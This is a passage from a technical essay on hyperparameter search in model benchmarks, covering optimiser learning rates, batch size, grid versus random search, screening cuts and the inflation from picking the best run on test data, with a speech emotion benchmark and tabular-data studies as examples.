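where m and v are Adam's running averages of the weight's gradients and of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays near one value, m is close to g and √v is close to the size of g, so the fraction is close to 1 or −1. Adam then moves the weight by about η at each update, however large or small the gradient is.

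If a weight's gradient is steady at .001, Adam with a learning rate of .0001 moves the weight by about .0001 per update. SGD with a learning rate of .01 moves it by .00001, a tenth as much, even though its learning rate is a hundred times higher. If the gradient were steady at .1 instead, SGD's step would be ten times larger than Adam's.

Google treats the learning rates of SGD and Adam as different hyperparameters with the same name, and says that their useful ranges are typically several orders of magnitude apart. For example, in *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) carefully tuned both on a language model with 160 million weights and settled on learning rates of .25 to 1 for SGD and .001 to .004 for Adam, a ratio of about 250.

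SGD with momentum adds a fraction γ of the previous update direction to each new one, so every gradient keeps affecting the weights for many updates. To account for this, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee et al., 2018) defines an effective learning rate of η / (1 − γ). With γ = .9, a nominal learning rate η of .01 acts in the long run like .1. The speech benchmark's papers list SGD without a value for momentum, so its three SGD learning rates could correspond to quite different effective rates.

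This suggests that the grid covered mainly the upper part of Adam's useful range and the lower part of SGD's. For the pretrained speech transformers, even the grid's lowest rate, .0001, may have been high with Adam. Separate lists for the two optimizers, such as .001, .0001 and .00001 for Adam and .1, .01 and .001 for SGD, would have required no extra runs.

Small batches may help explain why the best MSP-Podcast run used SGD, even though transformers have a reputation for needing Adam. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD with momentum can match Adam on language models when batches are small, but falls further behind as batch size grows. With batches of 8 and 16, SGD even outperformed Adam on models of 410 million and one billion weights. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) similarly found that four optimisers reached nearly the same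 loss with small batches but differed more with larger ones. Most of these experiments trained language models from random weights, so they make SGD's success on speech models with a batch size of 4 plausible but don't fully explain it.

### How batch size changes the right learning rate

A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy but gives fewer updates in a fixed number of epochs. How far these effects offset each other depends on the optimiser. Srećković and colleagues analyse this with a simpler optimiser related to Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

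If the random error in a single example's gradient for some weight is normally distributed and ten times as large as the true gradient, the average over a batch of 4 has the right sign 57.9% of the time. Out of 1,000 updates, 579 move the weight the right way and 421 the wrong way, for a net progress of 158 steps. With a batch of 16, the sign is right 65.5% of the time, and the net progress over 1,000 updates is 310 steps. Quadrupling the batch almost doubles the progress per update, but the same number of epochs contains only 250 updates instead of 1,000, so total progress falls to about half.

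For plain SGD, the average movement per update is the same at either batch size, because random errors in the gradient cancel out on average. A quarter as many updates therefore makes a quarter of the progress. To compensate, the sign-based optimiser would need about twice the learning rate and SGD about four times. This reasoning underlies the two rules of thumb for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size.

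The calculation applies to early training, when the gradient still points steadily in one direction, and real training departs from it. Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser, tuning the learning rate separately at each batch size. They found that the best learning rates followed no simple relationship with batch size, and that scaling the rate in proportion to batch size failed on some problems and at some batch sizes. It seems safer to expect the best learning rate to rise with batch size than to rely on exact proportional scaling. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that the best learning rate for a small image network tended to rise with batch size. In the same experiment, raising the learning rate without adjusting momentum could make training oscillate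 without reaching its goal.

The best value of Adam's β2 setting also depends on the batch size. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and β2 sets how much of the old average carries over at each update. Marek and colleagues express this as a half-life, the amount of data after which an old gradient counts half as much. If β2 is .999, a common default, the half-life is 693 updates, which is about 2,800 recordings with a batch size of 4 and 11,100 with a batch size of 16. Marek and colleagues recommend keeping the half-life, measured in data, constant when the batch size changes. For batches of one, they therefore set β2 to .9999, and training was stable. They also reran an earlier experiment and showed that its poor results with small batches came from leaving β2 unadjusted.

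Marek and colleagues also found that small batches tolerate a wider range of learning rates than large ones. They measured this tolerance around the best learning rate for each batch size, and that rate is usually lower for small batches. A learning rate carried over from batches of 32 can therefore lie outside even this wider range, so the batch size of 4 may still have contributed to the failures in screening.

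### Should batch size be in the grid at all?

Experiments by Shallue and colleagues strongly support Google's advice to leave batch size out of the search. The researchers found no evidence that larger batches necessarily make models worse. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to studies that tuned less carefully at some batch sizes than at others, or set a budget that favoured one size.

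The speech benchmark probably fell short of all three conditions behind the advice:

- *The optimiser's settings are well tuned at each batch size.* Moving from a batch of 4 to 16 calls for a learning rate perhaps two to four times higher, but the grid moved in steps of ten.
- *Regularisation is sufficient and well tuned.* The grid didn't vary it. Shallue and colleagues note that larger batches may need more, because their gradients have less noise to hold back overfitting.
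- *Training has enough updates.* With the number of epochs fixed, larger batches left fewer of them.

The last condition probably matters most. Google distinguishes an epoch budget, which fixes the number of passes through the data, from a step budget, which fixes the number of updates. Srećković and colleagues tried both. With a fixed amount of text, SGD became steadily worse as batches grew. When they allowed more updates, it improved greatly and could match or overtake Adam. The main problem was that training had ended too soon, although the first result alone might have suggested that large batches don't suit SGD.

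Batch size can affect the score when the number of epochs is fixed and the other settings are only roughly tuned, so searching over it can find better runs. The improvement comes partly from a better training length or a better ratio of learning rate to batch size, and both can be searched for more directly. Dropping batch size from the grid would free two thirds of its runs, so the same 18 runs could test nine learning rates with each optimiser, from .00001 to .1, each about 3.2 times the last.

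Recommendations differ somewhat on which batch size to fix. Google's rule of thumb is to use the largest one the hardware allows, mainly to finish training sooner. Marek and colleagues mainly want the best result from a given amount of computation and memory, so they recommend the smallest batch size that keeps the hardware fully busy. On a single graphics card, the two recommendations differ less than they seem to, because Google also sees no benefit in a larger batch once the number of examples processed per second has stopped rising.

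### Signs of a bad grid

A best value at the edge of the grid is the clearest sign that the range may be too narrow. If the score is still rising at the highest learning rate tried, a higher one may do better, and Google advises extending the range and searching again. The winning MSP-Podcast run, for example, used SGD at .01, the highest rate in the grid. Such results will be common with a three-value grid because two of its values are edges, so it works better as the first of two rounds than as a complete search.

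Steps that are too coarse are harder to spot, because the results don't show that a better setting was missed. Suppose a model trains well only when the learning rate lies within a threefold range, such as .0002 to .0006. A grid with tenfold steps would miss that range about half the time, since a factor of 3 covers 48% of a factor of 10 on a logarithmic scale. A model with a wide range would lose little from the same grid. In practice, an earlier search missed the narrow ranges of Mamba and Hyena.

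Failed runs matter here as they did in screening. If every high learning rate fails for a model, it effectively had a smaller search than its competitors. Google also recommends checking for two other problems before trusting a search:

- Scores that are still improving in the last epoch. The best configuration may then just be the fastest one. This is a particular concern for the 5-epoch runs on MSP-Podcast.
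- Overfitting in some of the runs. A learning rate too low for good training can hold back overfitting, so a grid without proper regularisation may choose it for the wrong reason.

A plot of the validation score against each hyperparameter, with one point per run, shows most of these problems. Eighteen runs per model are enough for a useful plot.

The grid does not include the learning rate schedule. Google's *Learning rate*, an appendix to the playbook, recommends always using a schedule that changes the rate during training, with linear or cosine decay as the default. For Adam, it recommends tuning only the learning rate with fewer than 10 runs, and also β1, which controls the running average of gradients, with 10 to 25. Each model had nine Adam runs on the children's speech and three on MSP-Podcast, so by this rule all of these runs should have varied only the learning rate.

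Limiting the search in this way can distort a comparison of optimisers. *Benchmarking Optimizers*, a set of course notes, describes a 2019 study by Choi and colleagues which found that Adam had often looked worse than SGD with momentum because earlier researchers had tuned it too little. Adam could lose when only the learning rate was tuned, but tuning its other settings as well changed the comparison. This matters less when comparing models, as long as each model can use whichever optimiser works better for it.

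### Grid search against random search

The usual argument against grid search comes from James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio's 2012 paper on random search. A few hyperparameters often account for most of the differences in score, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. A grid with three learning rates and three values of an unimportant setting takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates, while nine random configurations would test nine.

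In the speech grid, each learning rate appears in six of the 18 runs, once for each combination of two optimisers and three batch sizes. If batch size made no difference, two thirds of the runs would be near-repeats. Random search, also in 18 runs, would try 18 different learning rates, about nine per optimiser. Its advantage grows with the number of hyperparameters, because adding one to a grid multiplies the runs without testing more values of the others.

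Random search also has a simple guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters. If 5% of the search space counts as good, a random configuration misses it with probability .95, and n independent ones all miss it with probability .95^n. Six runs therefore include at least one good configuration 26% of the time, 18 runs 60% and 60 runs 95%. But "good" is relative to the chosen space, so if the whole space is poor, the best 5% will be poor too.

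Independent random points can also cluster and leave gaps. Google's *Quasi-random search* therefore recommends sequences that spread points more evenly while keeping the values distinct, and describes the method as "jittered, shuffled grid search". It describes a grid as acceptable for one or two hyperparameters but not for more. By that standard, the MSP-Podcast grid, though coarse, had an acceptable number of hyperparameters, and the children's speech grid had one too many.

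Google researchers estimated how much the result of a small random search depends on luck. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 100 configurations, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate smaller budgets. The best error rate varied much more across samples of 6 runs than across samples of 20. Even with 20 runs, the difference between a very lucky search and a very unlucky one was probably larger than the typical difference between retrained copies of one model, which was about 0.1 percentage points on an error rate of about 23%.

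A fixed grid has no such variation, because repeating the search tries the same points, but those points may happen to suit some models better than others. A grid also lets researchers compare all the models at every configuration, which would have been useful for checking how the ranking depends on the shared configuration. Random search allows the same comparison if the researchers draw the configurations once and use that list for every model.

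### A test on 59 datasets

*Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing hyperparameters on 59 datasets, a scale that would take a great deal of computation with large neural networks. The task was to predict a number in 36 of the datasets and one of two classes in the other 23. Tree-boosting, a leading method for data in tables, builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

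The grid combined three learning rates, three minimum numbers of examples per leaf (an end point of a tree), three regularisation strengths and five limits on the number of leaves, for 135 configurations. Random search, Gaussian-process optimisation, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) and SMAC each ran 135 trials as well. The last three use the results so far to predict which configuration to try next. Hyperband, which starts many configurations with little training and stops the worst ones early, used a similar amount of training in total. Koster and Sigrist split each dataset into training and test data in five ways, and they repeated every search that involved chance with 20 random seeds. They chose configurations on validation data and reported test scores.

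The table gives their results on a scale where 1 is the best score seen on a dataset and 0 is the tenth-percentile score. The ranks run from 1 to 7 and are averaged over datasets.

| Method | Numerical prediction: score (rank) | Two classes: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | .898 (1.4) | .782 (1.9) |
| TPE | .845 (2.6) | .766 (2.4) |
| Random search | .814 (3.2) | .645 (4.1) |
| Gaussian process | .775 (3.7) | .755 (2.3) |
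| Fixed grid | .664 (4.4) | .572 (4.9) |
| Hyperband | .584 (5.8) | .502 (5.7) |
| Default values | .181 (6.9) | .115 (6.8) |

SMAC came first on every measure and the default values came last, but the scale magnifies the differences. In plain classification accuracy, the grid ended on average 0.7% behind the best method on each dataset, random search 0.4% and the default values 2.9%. The gaps were wider in numerical prediction, where the grid's typical error was 6.2% above the best method's and random search's was 1.3% above.

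Grid and random search ran the same number of trials but covered different search spaces. Random search also varied the share of examples and of input columns used for each tree, and how finely the program divides numerical columns, while the grid kept these settings at their defaults. The grid's lower scores therefore reflect its smaller search space as well as the search method. This limit is realistic, since adding even one of those settings would multiply the grid's size, but the study doesn't show how the two methods would compare on the same space.

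All the methods did worse with fewer than about 100 trials, and several were still improving beyond that point. Koster and Sigrist warn that small budgets can distort conclusions about models as well as search methods. They also did not find a small group of hyperparameters that mattered much more than the rest. In their analysis of the classification tasks, the average effect of the most influential hyperparameter was only 1.85 times that of the least influential. This differs from the situation Bergstra and Bengio had in mind and would explain why good settings took so many trials to find.

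### How far the result carries over to neural networks

The figure of 100 trials does not apply directly to a search like the one on the speech models. Koster and Sigrist searched over seven or more hyperparameters, none of them clearly dominant. In fine-tuning a pretrained network, the learning rate usually matters far more than most other settings, and searching over one hyperparameter takes far fewer runs. Nine well-spaced learning rates may cover that dimension adequately, though nine trials would cover very little of a seven-dimensional space.

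The ranking of search methods may not carry over either. Adaptive methods learn from earlier results, so they have little to learn from when a laboratory trains many networks at the same time. Google reports from experience that under those conditions an adaptive method rarely beats a quasi-random search with twice as many runs. Neural networks' scores are also noisier. Koster and Sigrist could treat each configuration's validation score as fixed, but CNN14's two scores with the same hyperparameter values show that one run can mislead an adaptive search by .02 or more.

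The broader findings are likely to hold because they agree with other evidence on neural networks. Models tuned on coarse grids or left at default values perform below their potential, and Koster and Sigrist cite Bergstra and Bengio's result that random search also beat grid search on neural networks. Some of the speech models therefore probably fell short of their best scores with 18 configurations, and even more probably with six. Following the tree-boosting advice in full would take 500 runs per task for the five leaders, more than five times the 90 that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used on the children's speech. Extending the range of learning rates and dropping batch size from the grid would be a first improvement that takes much less compute.

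## How well the screening order predicts the tuned order

A two-phase comparison never tunes the models it drops, so the cut depends on an assumption about how much tuning would have helped them. The cut is safe only if tuning gains differ across models by less than the screening scores of kept and dropped models do.

How much a wrong screening order matters depends on the claim. A study names the wrong best model only if some dropped model would have beaten every kept one after tuning, but its list of the five best is wrong if a dropped model would have beaten even the weakest of the five.

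### The speech models before and after tuning

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues published both scores for five models on each task, which gives ten pairs of models per task. The counts below are calculated from their tables.

| Task | Spread of the five screening scores | Order reversed | Order unchanged | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | .008 | 9 | 0 | 1 (in screening) |
| Five classes | .048 | 7 | 2 | 1 (after tuning) |
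| MSP-Podcast | .072 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

On two classes, all nine pairs of models that were not tied in screening reversed order after tuning. The screening scores spanned only .008, while the 95% interval of a tuned score extends about .011 to either side, so the screening order carried very little information. The nine reversals are also weaker evidence than nine independent results, because six of them pair one of the two speech transformers, which gained .033 and .023 from tuning, with one of the other three models, none of which gained more than .002.

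The gaps were wider on five classes, but most pairs still reversed. On MSP-Podcast, where they were wider again, the only reversal was between two versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had been .006 apart. Sorting the 29 pairs with different screening scores by the size of the gap gives a similar picture:

| Screening gap | Pairs | Reversed | Tied after tuning | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under .01 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
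| .01 to .02 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Over .02 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Reversals were less common at larger gaps, but they still occurred with leads of more than .02. All four reversals in the last row come from the five-class task, and three of them involve Whisper-tiny, which had the largest gain (.074).

Comparing the screening order with the tuned order is a hard test of screening here, because most of the tuned models were near the top of the ranking, where scores are close together. Screening is probably much better at separating good models from bad ones. But choosing the top five also requires separating models with close scores. With two classes, 16 models scored within .02 below the fifth-best score. With five classes, 10 did, and on MSP-Podcast, 5 did.

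### Which models passed the cut

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the tuned models only as the five best performers from screening. That is accurate for MSP-Podcast, but the five they tuned on the children's speech were not the top five on either task.

| Tuned model | Screening rank, two classes | Screening rank, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | 1 | 14 |
| LSTM on 2010 features | 2 | 7 (tied) |
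| ResNet50 | 3 | 1 |
| w2v2-L-12-avd | 5 (tied) | 4 (tied) |
| Whisper-tiny | 5 (tied) | 18 |

The papers give no further rule. The list is consistent with taking the seven best models on two classes and dropping two, though this is only a guess. One of the两 dropped models would be Whisper-base, which came fourth but scored at chance on five classes. The other would be the "robust" wav2vec 2.0, which tied for fifth and is the model that w2v2-L-12-avd was made from.

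A strict top-five cut would have changed the winner of the five-class task. Whisper-tiny won after tuning with a score of .454, but it had ranked only 18th of 43 in screening on that task. The cut would have excluded it and CNN14, which reached .448 after tuning. It would have kept ResNet50, HuBERT large, ConvNeXt-base and two versions of wav2vec 2.0 (the robust one and w2v2-L-12-avd). Of these five, only w2v2-L-12-avd and ResNet50 were tuned, and they reached .448 and .423, so the cut would have lowered the best score by at most .006.

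A strict cut on two classes would have left one place after the top four for three models tied at .684. Two of those three finished first and second after tuning.

The table also helps show whether any model that was actually dropped might have won. For each task, it gives the tuning gain that the best-scoring dropped model would have needed to win.

| Task | Winning tuned score | Best dropped model | Gain needed to win | Largest gain among the tuned models |
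|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | .717 | Whisper-base, .686 | more than .031 | .033 |
| Five classes | .454 | HuBERT large, .418 | more than .036 | .074 |
| MSP-Podcast | .650 | ConvNeXt-small, .531 | more than .119 | .054 |

On MSP-Podcast, the winner would probably have beaten any dropped model that had trained properly, even if that model had been tuned. The other top-five places are much less certain, because EfficientNet's tuned score of .531 only equalled ConvNeXt-small's untuned score. On five classes, three of the five tuned models gained more than HuBERT large would have needed to win, so there is a real chance that the study missed the best model. Any two-phase study can check its dropped models this way without extra runs.

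### The probability of being overtaken

A simple model gives a rough idea of how large a gap is large enough. Suppose every model's tuning gain is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s. A model that trails by d overtakes when its gain exceeds the leader's by more than d. The difference between two such gains has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s√2, so

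probability of overtaking = Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The mean gain cancels out.

The five gains on MSP-Podcast have a standard deviation of about .028. With a gap of .02, the formula gives Φ(−.51), or about 31%. The other two tasks give different values of s and so different probabilities:

| Gap after screening | Two classes (s = .021) | MSP-Podcast (s = .028) | Five classes (s = .037) |
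|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| .02 | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| .04 | 9% | 16% | 22% |

The risk of dropping the model that would be best after tuning also depends on how many models are just below the cut. Each has little chance of beating all the kept models, but the chance that at least one does grows with their number. Suppose that five kept models have equal screening scores, ten dropped models are all .02 behind, and s is .028. The best of the fifteen after tuning would be one of the dropped models about 35% of the time. If the ten were .04 behind, this would fall to about 12%.

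These figures are only illustrative, because five gains are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even if the gains were normally distributed, the 95% interval for s on MSP-Podcast would run from about .017 to .080, which would put the probability at a gap of .02 anywhere from 20% to 43%. The gains also combine the effect of the hyperparameters with the effects of chance and a change in training length.

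The formula's assumptions are also doubtful. Gains depended on the type of model, since nearly all the large ones went to speech transformers. They probably depended on the screening score too. Models that pass the cut have, on average, had more luck in screening than those just below it, so they tend to gain less from tuning. This makes overtaking more likely than the formula implies. A normal distribution also doesn't account for failed runs. HuBERT base scored .250 on MSP-Podcast, so the formula gives it almost no chance of catching even EfficientNet, although a learning rate that let it train might add .25 or more.

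### Default and tuned rankings on tabular data

Much better evidence comes from benchmarks on tabular data, where models train quickly enough to tune them all. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets. It scored 14 of the models with both a default configuration and the best of 200 random configurations, chosen on validation data. The project trained about 25 million model instances, which would have taken roughly 15 years without parallel computing.

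TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of entries, and a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 10 of 11 matches. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000. The table shows the seven models with the best default ratings. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM are tree-boosting programs, TabM, ModernNCA and RealMLP are neural networks, and TabPFNv2 is a foundation model, a network pretrained to make predictions on new tables.

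| Model | Default Elo | Tuned Elo | Tuned rank among the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1317 | 1346 | 7 |
| ModernNCA | 1302 | 1404 | 5 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 6 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 3 |

Tuning changed the order of 11 of the 91 pairs among the 14 models (12%). Nine of those 11 were among the 21 pairs in this table, and only 2 were among the other 70. The default ranking was therefore reliable for telling strong models from weak ones but much less reliable among the strong ones.

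A top-five cut on the default ratings would have kept CatBoost, which ranked first after tuning, but dropped LightGBM and XGBoost, which ranked third and fourth. Tuning raised LightGBM's rating by 244 points and CatBoost's by only 43. With a 244-point gain, tuned LightGBM would be expected to beat its default version on about 80% of datasets.

The overtaking formula predicts the number of reversals fairly well here. The 14 gains have a standard deviation of about 71 points. With that value, the probabilities for all 91 pairs add up to about 9 expected reversals, and the actual number was 11. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because the standard deviation comes from the same gains that produced the reversals.

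Some of the reversals may not be real differences. Four involve TabPFNv2, which could not run on 18 of the 51 datasets. For those datasets, the ranking uses the default random forest's results instead. Without TabPFNv2, 7 of 78 pairs reversed. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which uses TabArena as an example, notes that many of the models' Elo intervals overlap, so neighbours in the ranking may be tied.

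How well the screening order predicts the final order also depends on whether the final score comes from one tuned configuration or an ensemble of several. Erickson and colleagues combined several configurations of each model by taking a weighted average of their predictions. Ranked by these ensembles, RealMLP came first of the 14 models, although it was fifth with default settings and sixth after ordinary tuning. Keeping only the top four models by default rating would have excluded it.

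Screening like that done on the speech models probably predicts the tuned order less well than TabArena's defaults do, for two reasons. Each tabular model had its own default configuration, often chosen with its developers' help, whereas the speech models had to share one that suited some of them badly. An Elo rating also draws on dozens of datasets with repeated training, which averages out much of the luck that remains in a single run on one dataset.

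### Which models gain from tuning

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Each search had a time limit and tried up to 100 configurations. They counted how often the tuned version beat the default on the test data.

| Model | Tuned version better | Default version better |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.5% | 5.4% |
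| XGBoost | 84.0% | 14.9% |
| RealMLP | 79.6% | 19.4% |
| CatBoost | 63.4% | 31.2% |
| TabDPT | 51.1% | 42.6% |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 42.5% | 46.2% |

Across all models and datasets, tuning made the test result worse about a quarter of the time. For the foundation models TabDPT and TabPFNv2.5, tuning was about as likely to help as not. Screening with default settings therefore shows such models close to their best but understates XGBoost or a support vector machine. These frequencies don't measure the size of the gains, but they suggest that differences in gains are partly predictable from the type of model. A good rule for choosing which models to tune could take this into account.

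Foundation models have since moved further ahead. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that TabArena's leaderboard had grown to 109 entries covering 59 models by late 2026. On BeyondArena, a larger collection of 142 datasets, the full ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) has foundation models with default settings in all the top places, ahead of tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP and TabM. A cut on default scores can't drop an older model that would have won after tuning there, because the leaders' default scores already beat the older models' best scores. Tuning could still change the order among the foundation models.

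Even after tuning, the best method depends on the data. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) compares 58 methods on BeyondArena in default, tuned and ensembled form. With tuning and ensembling, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular had a median error 6.04% below that of a tuned simple network, while a version of LightGBM with extra data preparation was 1.34% below. But that version of LightGBM did better than Kumo-Tabular on large datasets and on datasets where related rows must stay together when the data are split.

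In an older comparison, the screening order held despite very large gains from tuning. Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models*, tested models that produce artificial tables resembling real ones. Their main measure is how well a classifier can tell artificial rows from real ones, where .50 means guessing and 1.00 means always being right, so lower is better. The researchers ran up to 300 trials per model on each of three splits of 16 datasets.

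| Model | Median with original settings | Median after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TabSyn | .71 | .64 |
| TabDDPM | .77 | .67 |
| TVAE | .98 | .81 |
| CTGAN | .99 | .83 |

Tuning did not change the order of the four neural networks. TVAE and CTGAN improved the most, by .17 and .16, but they had started more than .20 behind TabDDPM. Tuning did move TVAE and CTGAN past SMOTE, a simple method that creates new rows by interpolating between existing ones and scored .90. Screening with the original settings would therefore have ranked them below a method that they could easily beat after tuning.

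The tuned order also depends on the tuning budget. With extensive tuning, the diffusion models TabSyn and TabDDPM, which generate data by gradually removing noise, generally did best. Kindji and colleagues report that these models' advantage was no longer significant when every model had the same limited GPU time for tuning and training.

### Choosing a cut

Tuning a fixed number of models, such as the best five, lets researchers know in advance how much tuning they will have to do, but it ignores how close the scores are. The gap between the fifth and sixth models was .006 on MSP-Podcast and only .002 on five classes. Both gaps are much smaller than the change in CNN14's score between two runs with the same hyperparameter values, which was .020 or more.

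A margin rule instead keeps every model within a certain distance of the leader. The overtaking formula can suggest a distance. With s at .028, a model has a 10% chance of overtaking the leader when it trails by about .05, so a margin of .05 would drop only models with a smaller chance than that. The number of speech models that pass depends heavily on the task:

| Margin from the leader | Two classes | Five classes | MSP-Podcast |
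|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| .02 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| .03 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| .05 | 27 | 19 | 3 |

Whisper-tiny trailed by .048 on five classes, so it would have just passed with a margin of .05. But with 18 configurations per model, that margin would have increased the tuning phase from 90 runs to 486 on two classes and from 90 to 342 on five classes. On MSP-Podcast, it would have reduced the number of runs from 30 to 18. When more models fall within the margin than the budget allows, one screening run can't narrow the field that far. Researchers can then tune more models with a smaller grid each, or make several smaller cuts as more results come in.

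A quota reserves places for different families of models. Gains from tuning seem to depend on the family, so tuning one member of each can reveal a whole family that the shared configuration suits poorly. A quota also keeps near-copies of one model from taking all the places. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a family. If the families were the speech study's five broad groups, taking the best of each on five classes would have selected the LSTM, ResNet50, a small network on raw sound, a speaker-recognition network called ETDNN (pretrained with labels) and HuBERT large (pretrained mainly without them). This would have excluded all three models that did best after tuning. Whisper-tiny would have passed if the Whisper models had counted as their own family, but families that narrow would number about 15 and require roughly 270 tuning runs per task. A quota is therefore more useful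 for learning how gains differ between families than for finding the best model.

Rerunning failed runs with a lower learning rate takes less compute than any of these. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues did something similar for models that had run out of graphics memory, repeating those evaluations on cards with 80 gigabytes instead of 24. This recovered 16 results. No model moved more than one place in the overall ranking, but the top two by average rank swapped positions. On the classification tasks alone, TabPFN-Wide, a model built for tables with very many columns, rose from twelfth to ninth by average rank. These hardware failures affected only about 2% of results. Failed runs were far more common in the speech benchmark, so rerunning them could matter much more there.

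Screening often takes a small share of the total computing time. In TabBioMed, running every model with its default settings took only 5%, and tuning and retraining took the rest. Erickson and colleagues similarly suggest that developers first test a new model on a reduced version of TabArena with its default configuration and, optionally, a small number of random ones, such as 25. They use the results to decide which models to add to the full benchmark first.

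None of these rules can be used to measure how often the cut drops a model it should have kept, because all of them leave the dropped models untuned. In *Two-Step Hyperparameter Optimization Method*, Yu, Pritchard and colleagues (2023) made a similar cut among 10,000 configurations of a network for climate simulations. They trained every configuration on part of the data, then retrained the best 50 on all of it. Even when the first step used only about 5,000 of 20 million examples, its best 50 performed about as well after retraining as those chosen with the full data. Their task was more forgiving than a comparison of models, because many configurations were good enough and their exact order didn't matter.

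They also retrained groups of 50 from far below the cut, such as those ranked 1,001 to 1,050 and 2,001 to 2,050. A model comparison could do the same by tuning a few randomly chosen models that had missed the cut. Three models would have added 54 runs to each of the children's speech tasks. Three are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they would have provided the first tuning gains from models chosen without regard to their screening scores.

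## Selecting the best run: validation data, test data and chance

In the speech benchmark, a screening score comes from a single run, while a tuned score is the highest of 18 test scores, or of six on MSP-Podcast. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if all the configurations are equally good, because chance has usually raised the top score. Part of a tuning gain can therefore be due to chance rather than a better model.

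### How far the best of several runs overstates a model

Suppose all of a model's configurations have the same true score, meaning the average over many retrainings, and single runs scatter around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of n runs lies x standard deviations above the true score if one run lands at x and the other n − 1 land below it. Any of the n runs can be the best one, so the expected excess, in units of s, is

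n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second-best run, the third-best and so on. A University of Washington table lists the value for six runs as 1.267, and numerical integration gives the others below.

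| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best | Excess if s = .01 | Chance of beating one run of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.27s | .013 | 86% |
| 18 | 1.82s | .018 | 95% |
| 30 | 2.04s | .020 | 97% |
| 90 | 2.47s | .025 | 99% |

The last column can be calculated without an integral. If a tuned model has 18 runs and an equally good model has one, each of the 19 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the tuned model wins 18 times out of 19.

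Suppose two models both have a true score of .680 and s is .01. If a laboratory trains the first model once, it can expect a score of .680. If it trains the second with 18 configurations, none better than the others, it can expect a best score of .698. The second model then seems to lead by .018, although the two are equal. A bootstrap interval based only on the test recordings would not correct for this. If it extended .011 to either side, as on the two-class task, it would run from .687 to .709 and miss the true score.

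The speech papers do not report repeated runs, so the value of s is unknown. If it were .01, the gain expected from luck alone would be .018, the same as the average tuning gain on the children's speech. Luck could not plausibly produce Whisper-tiny's gain of .074, which would be about five standard deviations higher. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a fixed random seed, which makes a run repeatable, but luck still affects each configuration differently because a new learning rate changes every update.

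The inflation is smaller when the configurations' true scores differ, because more of the best run's lead then comes from better settings. If the true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation t, luck accounts for an average share s² / (s² + t²) of the best run's lead over the average run. With s at .01 and t at .02, the best of 18 runs lies about .041 above the average, and .008 of that lead is due to luck.

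This kind of selection favors an erratic model over a stable one, even when both get the same grid. If two models are equally good, one with an s of .015 would gain .027 from the best of 18 runs, and one with an s of .005 would gain .009.

### What the speech benchmark chose on the test set

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used the two validation children only to choose the best epoch of each run. For each model, they then kept the configuration that scored highest on the official test set.

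Choosing the configuration inflated the test score because the winner was picked and scored on the same recordings. The epoch was chosen using two validation children whose recordings do not count towards the reported result, so that choice did not inflate the score, even if the epoch came first because it happened to suit those children.

The researchers call this a "generally bad practice", but they did it to see how well the models could do under the most optimistic conditions, with almost unlimited attempts at the test set. Their best scores were .717 on two classes and .454 on five. The winners of the 2009 competition had reached .703 and .417, and a combination of the top entries had reached .712 and .440.

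An optimistic bound suits their argument that progress has been modest, because inflating the scores makes that conclusion harder to reach. But the bound is optimistic only about selecting the best run, and a better grid might have raised the scores further.

The 2009 scores were probably inflated too, because each entrant had 25 attempts and the winner was the best of several teams. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say their own larger number of runs makes the gains even less impressive. If all runs were equally good, the expected excess would grow from 1.97s for the best of 25 to 2.47s for the best of 90, the number of tuning runs on each task. With s at .01, that difference is .005, as large as the lead over the combined 2009 entries on two classes.

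The same choice does more harm to a ranking of the 43 models, because only the five tuned ones benefit from it.

### When every model is selected on test data

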